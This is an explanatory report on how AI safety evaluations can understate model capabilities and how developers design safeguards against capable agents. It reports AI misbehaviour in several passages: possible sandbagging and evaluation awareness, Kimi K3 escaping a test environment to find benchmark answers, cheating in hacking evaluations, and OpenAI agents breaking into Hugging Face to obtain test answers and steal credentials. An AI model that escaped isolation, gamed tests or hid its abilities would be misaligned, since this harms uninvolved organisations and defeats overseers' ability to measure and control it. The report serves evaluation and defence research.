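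Anthropic lists among its limitations the two possibilities that would most weaken the argument: that covert capabilities are stronger than it believes, and that evaluation awareness is more common. Because of this uncertainty, it rated the overall risk as low, although its claims together implied that the risk was very low. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low but not negligible. thezvi has doubts about the evidence but thinks the first claim is probably true for now and will become less so.

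An outside review could in principle supply the independent evidence that the argument needs. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examines the argument. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. Reviewers with this access can judge whether Anthropic's conclusions follow from the evidence it reports, but they would need to run their own tests to find out whether the models held back in the underlying ones.

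## Can a dangerous ability arrive before the tests show it?

A test score describes an agent only on the day of the test, even if the developer has given the agent good tools, trained it on the right tasks and found no sign that it is holding back. But the developer will rely on that score for months while improving the agent and training the next one. How long the result stays useful depends on how fast abilities grow and whether they grow smoothly.

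### The debate over sudden jumps

Researchers first debated this question about language models that answered one question at a time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems across several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then their scores rose sharply. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, testing a small model gives a developer no warning that a larger one will have them.

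Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that scoring methods often create the apparent jumps in ability. An arithmetic answer usually counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, it gets a five-digit answer right with probability p^5. As p rises steadily from 50% to 90%, the score rises from 3% to 59%, with most of the increase coming late. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, the jump became a smooth curve. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two strict scoring methods. The researchers also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing strict scoring methods.

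Their reply explains many of the jumps, but perhaps not all. It also suggests that if the underlying skill grows smoothly, testers can track it and anticipate the jump.

### Ten steps in a row

All-or-nothing scoring is often right for agents. An agent that completes nine stages of a ten-stage attack but fails the last has not stolen the data, unless a person can finish the job. If ten steps each succeed independently with the same probability, the chance of completing the task is that probability to the tenth power.

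| Success on each step | Success on the whole ten-step task |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Skill on each step improves gradually, but the harm depends on the chance of completing the whole task, shown in the second column. If an agent succeeds at each step 70% of the time, a tester who makes ten attempts at the task will see only failures three times in four. At 90% per step, that happens only about once in 70 tests. The same test can therefore go from usually showing no successes to almost always showing at least one between one model and the next, without an unusually large improvement in skill.

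In longer tasks, a small gain in reliability at each step raises the chance of finishing by a larger factor. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. If every step were equally hard, an agent would need about a 93% chance of success on each step to finish 10% of the time. At 97%, it would finish 38% of the time.

Real steps are neither equally hard nor independent, and a good agent can recover from a mistake. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes models' ability to finish longer tasks mainly to their becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. If an agent succeeds on 70% of steps at the first attempt, but notices each failure and gets one more try, it completes 91% of steps. Its chance of finishing ten steps rises from 3% to 39%. A tester who measured only first attempts at each step would not have predicted that rise, because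 the agent's first attempts are no better than before.

### Precursor tests and safety margins

Developers try to get a warning by testing for a precursor, a lesser ability they expect to appear before the dangerous one. The gap between the two, which some companies call a "safety buffer", gives the developer time to strengthen its safeguards. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, which sit below its critical levels, work this way. In the ideal case that Barnett and Thiergart describe, a test that doesn't find the precursor provides assurance for a limited amount of further scaling. Confidence falls as scaling continues, and the developer tests again before reaching that limit. They found that the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies stated the safety buffer idea explicitly. OpenAI's framework and a later version of Anthropic's policy relied on it implicitly.

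Testing for a precursor to a dangerous ability gives a warning only if the precursor exists, evaluators can measure it, and they detect it before the dangerous ability arrives. One failure Barnett and Thiergart describe is that, if tests are too far apart, an agent can reach both the precursor level and the dangerous level between one test and the next. The developer then finds the warning sign and the danger at the same time. More frequent tests or a lower alert threshold would help.

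In the other failure, the dangerous ability arrives without an earlier precursor, and no testing schedule can fix that. This could happen if a third factor produced the precursor and the dangerous ability at the same time. Barnett and Thiergart's examples include research breakthroughs and better elicitation, which can raise ability without a new model. They also point out that a model that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous task might learn the missing skills during the task from the material it is working with.

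Barnett and Thiergart show that the assumption behind precursor tests is unproven, but they don't show that it is false. The assumption is fairly safe for a multi-stage attack, since an agent must complete each stage to complete the attack. Researchers know less about the component skills of something like deceiving overseers, so a developer has less reason to expect a warning in that case.

A late warning is also more dangerous when the concern is a misaligned agent than when it is misuse by people. To guard against misuse, a developer surprised by a new model can still test it thoroughly after training and decide not to release it, as long as nobody steals the weights first. But a misaligned model could do harm during training or while the developer's own staff are using it, so a test after training may be too late.

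### How quickly a result goes out of date

The evaluator METR measures an agent's ability by its "time horizon". METR gives agents more than a hundred software tasks and estimates how long each task takes a human expert. For each agent, it then fits a curve relating that time to the agent's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. This time indicates how difficult the task is, and the agent usually works several times faster than the human.

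*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on METR's plot, before its November update, as four months. If the doubling time is d and the delay is t, the horizon grows during the delay by a factor of

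2^(t/d)

If the length of tasks that agents can finish doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, during an evaluation that takes six months to produce a result. If an agent could finish four-hour tasks when the evaluation began, its successors could finish tasks of about 11 hours by the time the result arrived.

| Doubling time | Growth in two weeks | Growth in six months | Growth in nine months |
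|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.05 times | 1.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 4 months | 1.08 times | 2.8 times | 4.8 times |
| 3 months | 1.1 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 8 times | 23 times |

Running the test need not take long. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, including choosing a scaffold, making about 1,000 runs and checking them for cheating. Most of a six-month delay would therefore come from the gap between scheduled tests, writing harder tasks, or trials with human volunteers, such as the 153-person laboratory trial of mid-2025 models that CSIS was citing in 2026.

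The same formula gives the size of the safety margin needed. Suppose a developer tests every six months and needs three more months to put stronger safeguards in place. In the worst case, the agent passes the alert threshold the day after a test, and the stronger safeguards are ready nine months later. With a four-month doubling time, the alert threshold would have to be about a fifth of the dangerous level, and with a two-month doubling time, about a twenty-third. Halving the doubling time squares the margin required, so a policy that was cautious when it was written can become inadequate if progress speeds up.

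These calculations assume that danger depends only on task length, which is a simplification. A horizon is also an average over uneven abilities. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the dangerous task suits the model, the model will be able to do it well before its horizon reaches the length of that task.

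### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented recent case of an ability arriving early is in hacking. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and described it as a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and compared the model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval three to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval one to five months).

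A developer that had used the trend to schedule its safeguards for this level of ability would have had them ready about seven months late. In an AISI test on a simulated industrial control system, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

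The jump was easy to miss at first. Several of the benchmarks people first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 could not distinguish the two, because both models scored close to the maximum. Some comparisons also used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The gap became clear once evaluators tested the April version and harder benchmarks came out. So a test of an early version can be out of date by the time the model is finished, even if both versions have the same name.

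Still, Anthropic found the ability before release. The company was worried enough to give the model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software. Forecasts based on the trend would have failed here, but examining the finished model worked, as Barnett and Thiergart expect for misuse when evaluators are thorough.

Epoch AI is much less sure that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned. Epoch AI concludes that earlier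 models were already very good at finding flaws.

That conclusion makes Mythos Preview look less remarkable, but it offers little reassurance about testing. Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws that was still hard enough to tell the best models apart. Models may have acquired much of this ability some time before 2026, and nobody can say exactly when.

### Forecasters and the early-warning threshold

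People who forecast AI progress have mostly underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. So did Todd, whose own 2025 figures were meant to show what would happen if existing trends continued. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that events they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

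Eighteen months is a short record, and most of the forecasts were about AI progress in general rather than specific dangers. But if informed people usually underestimate AI progress, a developer that bases its safety margin on their consensus will usually make it too small.

The automation of AI research is a harder case because it could shorten the doubling time. Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI doubling the pace at which AI abilities improve. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public report in August described AI as speeding up the company's research considerably, but less than twofold. A private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

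In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR found it plausible, though not certain, that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning is meant to come while the risk is still low. The example shows that a threshold is hard to use when the best estimate is almost on it and the uncertainty extends well to either side.

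Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic based this on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones. In a safety report dated the day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold itself. Anthropic therefore acted on a forecast, before its tests of a released model gave a clear answer. Even so, the declaration came almost four months after the date of the models that METR thought might have crossed the threshold. If the task horizon doubles every four months, it would nearly double in that time.

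METR also made a broader estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to three times, as the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

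The acceleration was hard for outsiders to see because, according to Mowshowitz, it shows only when unreleased models are included. He says that from public models alone, one could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single step at Mythos. Readers also have to take much of the estimate on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

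### Where the trend did predict ability

The record also contains successes, and METR's time horizon is the clearest. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, and this possible bias remains untested.

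The horizons themselves were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a four-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress. METR's data are therefore better for estimating how fast agents are improving than for deciding whether a particular agent has passed a capability threshold.

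A forecaster also had to pick the right trend. METR measured OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and put its horizon at around 110 minutes. Doubling that every seven months gives about six and a half hours by May 2026, and doubling it every four months gives about 16 and a half. That month, METR added an estimate for the early version of Mythos Preview. It was above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considered its measurements unreliable. The faster trend had predicted this well, but the slower one, which had described the data since 2019, was too low by a factor of at least two and a half.

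General ability can follow the trend while one dangerous skill develops early. The finished Mythos Preview was months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but broader testing of its successor, Claude Mythos 5, found results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. METR (2026) ran those tests before release, using 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, so the tests could not put an upper limit on its ability. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that last several weeks. It based that view partly on the trend and on evidence Anthropic had shared, because its own tasks were no longer hard enough.

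METR has since extended its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities that are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that the update adds much longer tasks and some that need judgement. METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend based on tasks that a computer can mark may therefore suggest that agents will be able to run a research programme sooner than they actually will.

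Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that such trends already exaggerate what agents can do at work. He compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and he says the gap is widening. If agents usually show an ability on tidy tests long before they can use it reliably in messy work, the tests give early warning, and developers have more time than calculations based on doubling times suggest.

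For hacking, they should not count on that extra time. Attackers can check an exploit and retry it, so they need far less than 80% reliability. CSIS adds that hacking takes place entirely on computers and that training favours skills that are easy to check. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's real systems while still taking a test.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider annual assessments too slow if the most consequential abilities arrive in the late 2020s. They recommend continuously tracking several indicators, including task horizons, scores on private benchmarks and the share of AI research that AI does, with systems designed to detect breaks in trends as well as extend them. A developer doing this would catch a jump like Mythos Preview's sooner, but would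 still need safeguards it could switch on within weeks.

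## What does a defence that assumes high capability look like?

A developer can avoid a last-minute rush by building safeguards for an agent more capable than its tests have shown. Engineers in older fields also design for attackers whose skill they have never measured. They assume that the attacker has many advantages, but always within some limit.

### Three precedents

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key. Cryptographers still follow this principle by publishing the method and keeping only the key secret, so nobody has to estimate how good the enemy's spies are. They do assume that the key stays secret and that the attacker's computing power is limited. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion a second would need about ten billion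 billion years to try them all. Skill helps an attacker only if it lets them find a shortcut, and cryptographers' main evidence that no shortcut exists is that capable people have looked for one and failed.

Network engineers use a rule called "assume breach". They assume that an attacker already controls a machine inside the network, so they check requests from inside as strictly as those from outside. They also divide the network into sections and give each account only the permissions its work needs (least privilege). They don't extend the assumption to the system that decides who gets access. An attacker who took over that system could grant themselves any permission, so engineers protect it most heavily and try to catch intruders before they reach it.

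In nuclear security, the regulator writes a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat. The American version includes cyberattacks and well-trained attackers who are willing to die and have automatic weapons, vehicle bombs and help from an insider. The exact numbers are secret. Mock attackers regularly test the guards. The government, not the plant's operator, is responsible for defending against a foreign army.

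The nuclear version is the most useful model for an AI developer because it is a written description that people can criticise and update. If a developer promises to "assume the worst" without such a description, its engineers have nothing definite to build for.

### Four levels of assumed ability

The lowest capability a defence can assume is the agent's best test result. Under that assumption, every familiar safeguard works about as well as it did in testing, since testers can run the agent against the actual filters and isolation and see whether it gets through. But the safeguards may fail if the tests understate what the agent can do, for example because of poor tools, hidden ability or a result that is months old.

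A safety margin allows for those errors. The developer keeps the same kinds of safeguard but strengthens them before the scores require it, as OpenAI did when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. The difficulty is choosing a margin large enough to cover both delay and under-elicitation.

A developer can instead ignore the scores and assume that the agent is as capable as a top human expert. One advantage is that the developer can hire such experts to attack its safeguards. If the experts fail, an agent of equal skill will probably fail too. However, many copies of an agent can work at once. A hundred copies running day and night work as many hours each week as 420 people working 40 hours each. Safeguards that rely on attackers getting tired or running out of time are therefore weaker against an agent than against the experts who tested them.

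At the highest level, the developer assumes the agent is more capable than any human. Nobody can hire testers that capable, so the developer has to rely on safeguards that don't depend on the agent lacking skill. The table gives rough judgements of how well common safeguards hold up at the two higher levels.

| Safeguard | Agent as capable as a top expert | Agent more capable than any human |
|---|---|---|
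| Least privilege | Works if staff keep permissions few and review them | Limits what the agent starts with, but it may find ways to gain more |
| Isolation | Works if the software is hardened and has few connections | Dependable only where there is no connection, or where a proof covers it |
| Vetted access | Keeps out most malicious users | Still keeps them out, but honest users may not recognise harmful output |
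| Filters | Stop most users, though experts may disguise or split up requests | May not recognise what is harmful |
| Removal of dangerous training material | Does little if general skills are enough | Does little, since the agent could work out what is missing |
| Protection of the weights | Can stop criminals, but perhaps not a leading state | No known design is sure to work |

Isolation has already failed in cases that didn't require superhuman ability. The OpenAI models that broke out of a hacking test are one example. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports another, in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in August 2026 to look up a benchmark's answers online. An ordinary test environment is therefore too weak for a developer who assumes that agents have even expert-level skill.

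Vetted access protects only against misuse, so the developer needs least privilege and isolation to protect against an agent that causes harm on its own. Researchers are also studying how to get useful work safely from a model they assume is hostile.

### Proofs that hold against any attacker

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that the usual defences are no longer enough, because AI can easily find and exploit software bugs. Proofs could replace some of those defences, but writing them used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's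 No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. They restated each test's expected outcome as a requirement that the compiled program exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote a proof that the program meets this requirement, and a proof-checking program called Rocq verified it. Users do not have to trust Claude, because Rocq rejects any proof with a missing step.

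A fuzz test tries only a sample of the more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs of that size, and Wu and colleagues' example of a hidden block of failures shows why a sample cannot rule out a single bad input. The proof covers all of them, so if its assumptions are correct, no input can crash the program and even an attacker of unlimited skill could not find one that does.

The proofs cover only 239 specified entry points, not whole libraries. They assume that each program runs as a single sequence of instructions, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V chip, though most phones and laptops use other kinds of chip. A program that runs without crashing can still do the wrong thing, such as accept a false password. The researchers failed to prove some of their targets and are publishing the specifications for those too.

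*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) lists what people still have to trust when a computer has checked a proof: the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker. A mistake in any of them can invalidate the result. Keles is optimistic about the method but wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". Even the best-known examples of verified software, the seL4 operating system kernel and the CompCert compiler, have had bugs. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a more recent bug in a system, even though a verification team had proved strong security properties for parts of it.

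In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the chip behaves. People have to check and trust only those 26,000 lines, which is 0.4% of the length of the proofs. The proofs apply to the unmodified code and to a type of chip found in most phones, so they are closer to real use than the RISC-V proofs.

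The attacker's skill still matters outside the proof, because a more capable attacker is more likely to notice an error in the specification or a physical effect that the model of the chip leaves out. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who write for a company that sells verification, say in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become cheaper, the hard part is deciding what to prove. For an AI developer, the most valuable proofs would concern the software that confines an agent. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* names web browsers and operating systems as important targets for verification, since a flaw in a browser can let an attacker out of an isolated environment. It also says such proofs are rare because the tools may not exist, using them is expensive, and people may not adopt the verified version.

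### How HAWK lost its margin

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of checking that a message or website is authentic. Its designers intended it to resist quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US standard. They had published the design, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a way to weaken it. *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. People directed the work and checked the results, but the model did most of the research.

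The attack uses a previously unnoticed symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that it recovers the secret key of a small version, which the designers had set as a challenge, in three hours and 42 minutes on one 96-core server. The attack is still impractical against a full-sized version. The designers had aimed for 128 bits of security, meaning that an attack should take about 2^128 steps. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, by the cryptographer Aumasson (2026), says the new attack reduces this to at most 108 bits, which makes breaking HAWK about a million times easier, and speculatively to as few as 81. This estimate is more cautious than news reports that the attack had halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The article *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse* reports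 that HAWK then stopped competing to become a standard.

The 128-bit estimate depended on the best attack experts knew of. They had failed for two years to find a better one, but like an agent's failed tests, those failures could not establish an upper limit on what an attacker could do. An AI model then found a better attack. The review process exposed the flaw before any product used HAWK, but a criminal group could afford the $100,000, and an attacker with the same model could have kept the discovery secret.

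The same research also shows the value of a safety margin. Anthropic used the model to attack AES, the most widely used cipher. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds. The model made an existing attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack is still impractical. The model found nothing that threatens the full cipher, and Aumasson thinks this failure may be more significant than the improved attack. The other three rounds take little computation and protect users against better attacks than any now known.

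A designer who assumes that an attacker's ability exceeds any human's cannot be sure that any cipher lacks a shortcut. But the designer can avoid depending on a single one, for instance by requiring two signatures based on unrelated mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. Designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace a broken method also helps.

### What Moonshot took out

Moonshot planned to publish the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it could not rely on filters, vetted access or protection of the weights. Instead, it tried to make the model itself less dangerous. It had noticed that the model's hacking ability rose steadily with further training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the increase to security material in its general training data and security problems among its reinforcement learning tasks. It removed both and kept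 the ordinary programming tasks.

It then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual defences switched on. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program. The version without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released model on 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, succeeded on 33.3%.

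The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but this makes little difference to an attacker. Someone who wanted ten working attacks on flaws like those in the test would need about 12 flaws instead of 11. People who download the weights can also train the model on the material that Moonshot removed.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reported an outside test of the released model. On three new simulated networks with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which had been Anthropic's best model in June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Anyone designing defences against attackers with published models should therefore assume roughly this level of skill, regardless of what Moonshot removed.

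Removing training data is probably a poor defence against hacking because hacking draws on general skills. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and that the ability came from improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Removing data may work better where the danger depends on a small body of specialised facts, though a highly capable agent might find or rediscover them.

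Moonshot's stated aim was that published weights should not extend what attackers can already do; it did not promise that its model would be harmless. It says the model is still behind proprietary ones that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot also reported that a rival model with published weights, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. This is a different kind of bound because it compares the model with what attackers already have instead of with a level of harm. It allows the danger to rise whenever another company's model improves.

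### Choosing a bound

The main objection to worst-case design is that it has no natural stopping point. An attacker of unlimited ability might find a flaw in the isolation software, persuade an employee to help, or use a method that nobody has considered. Almost no safeguard would stop such an attacker, and a developer who took the assumption literally could not run the agent at all. The designer therefore has to limit the ability assumed and explain why the attacker, or the agent, will not exceed that limit. This requires an estimate of capability, which worst-case design was meant to avoid.

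The best-known attempt to set such bounds is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which concerns theft of a model's weights. In it, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels by the attacker each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, Level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and Level 5 the world's most capable institutions, even when the theft is their top priority. The report also identifies 38 distinct routes of attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could use each one, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, the security lab whose chief executive co-wrote the report. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker guesses that most leading AI companies are between Levels 2 and 3.

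Anthropic's (2026) announcement of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy quotes the RAND report's description of Level 5 as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. SecurityWeek adds that, according to the report, models that interact with the internet could not feasibly be protected against the most capable attackers. Many agents need the internet to do their work, so a developer who insisted on Level 5 could not release them.

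RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for purpose-built Level 5 facilities, where models could run but not be stolen. The design divides each facility into strictly separated parts, uses hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, and relies on formally verified rules for traffic between the parts. The effectiveness of these measures depends less on the attacker's skill than that of filters or monitoring does. But the design is for new buildings, and a company can't add it to the data centres it already has.

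Even Level 5 describes a limited attacker, since it is based on institutions that exist today. What attackers can do will also change. An essay published by the think tank IFP proposes a national effort to reach Level 5 and warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources. A syndicate with a good agent might then do what only a state could do before, and a company built to Level 3 would be less safe even if its defences stayed the same. To keep its assumed limit on attackers up to date, the company has to know what agents can do.

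The assumption that an agent is no better than a top human expert has the same weakness. Mythos Preview found a flaw in HAWK that human experts had missed, so the assumption was already doubtful for one branch of mathematics in July 2026. A designer who relies on it now has to say in which fields it still holds.

The objection shows that worst-case design still needs estimates of the agent's ability, but they can be much rougher. A developer that matches safeguards to a test score has to know the agent's ability fairly precisely, while one that defends against a top expert needs to know only that the agent is no better than that. If the agent is actually at apprentice level, a test that misses half of its ability may do no harm. Tests are also better suited to checking an upper limit than to measuring exact ability, since one clear success above the limit shows that it is too low. A formal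 decision rule could help the developer choose the limit, but it would need a probability for each level of ability.

In practice, companies choose bounds well below the worst case. Anthropic says the misuse protections it switched on in May 2025 are mainly for chemical and biological threats from people with relatively modest resources and expertise. When it wrote its first policy in 2023, it already expected strong protection against misuse by states to be difficult or impossible for one company. It hoped governments would help, much as they help protect a nuclear plant from a foreign army. In February 2026 it wrote that governments had moved slowly.

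## What does each approach cost?

Both approaches are expensive, and in the summer of 2026 several tests harmed organisations that had no part in them.

### Staff, time and computing

Evaluators rarely publish what a single evaluation costs. In its first year, UK AISI spent "thousands of hours" building tests of hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomy, safeguards and effects on society. Such tests also go out of date quickly, because new models soon score near the maximum on them. Running finished tests is faster than building them, and METR typically needs one to two weeks per model.

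The computing bill depends on how thorough the testers are. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it charged $10 per million tokens read by the model and $50 per million written. At those prices, a 50-million-token attempt costs between $500 and $2,500. Models were still improving at that budget on UK AISI's short hacking puzzles. The 299 straight failures needed to put a success rate below 1% would cost roughly $150,000 to $750,000 for each ability tested. Actual bills should be lower, because agents mostly re-read text they have already processed, and developers usually charge less for that. A company testing its own model also pays only for the computing rather than the list price.

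Testers can save money by running each test only as many times as they need to. AISI has released a tool that keeps running a test while the result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise enough. But somebody also has to check what the agents did. AISI found cheating in every one of its hacking evaluations, so its staff cannot rely on the scores alone.

Outside evaluators also have to obtain the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues report that these evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, which makes their tests less rigorous (*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026). Even AISI, a government body, cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). In September, Kelly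 relayed reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would give AISI its new models to test (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026), but AISI published results on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra three days later.

### Who gains from a low score?

If a developer matches its safeguards to test results, a low score saves it money. This gives it a reason to choose tasks that its model does badly on, or to stop improving the tools and prompts while the score is still comfortably low. This can happen without anyone lying, because a team choosing between two reasonable tests may prefer the one that lets the product ship. An outside evaluator has a weaker version of the same incentive if it depends on the developer's goodwill for access to its next model.

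For hacking, developers also have a commercial incentive to find a high score, because companies want to buy that skill for defence. In its launch announcement, Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 had "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world". No company advertises its model's ability to make pathogens or deceive its overseers, so the incentive to find a low score is probably strongest for those dangers. A developer that assumes its model has the ability removes this incentive, since a low score would not change its safeguards.

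### The incidents of summer 2026

In a hacking evaluation, testers switch off many of the agent's usual protections and tell it to break into something, so the test's isolation has to keep the agent away from everyone else's computers.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that this had failed during an internal test called ExploitGym. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they suspected it held the answers to the test. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data, and also used accounts on four other online services. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible.

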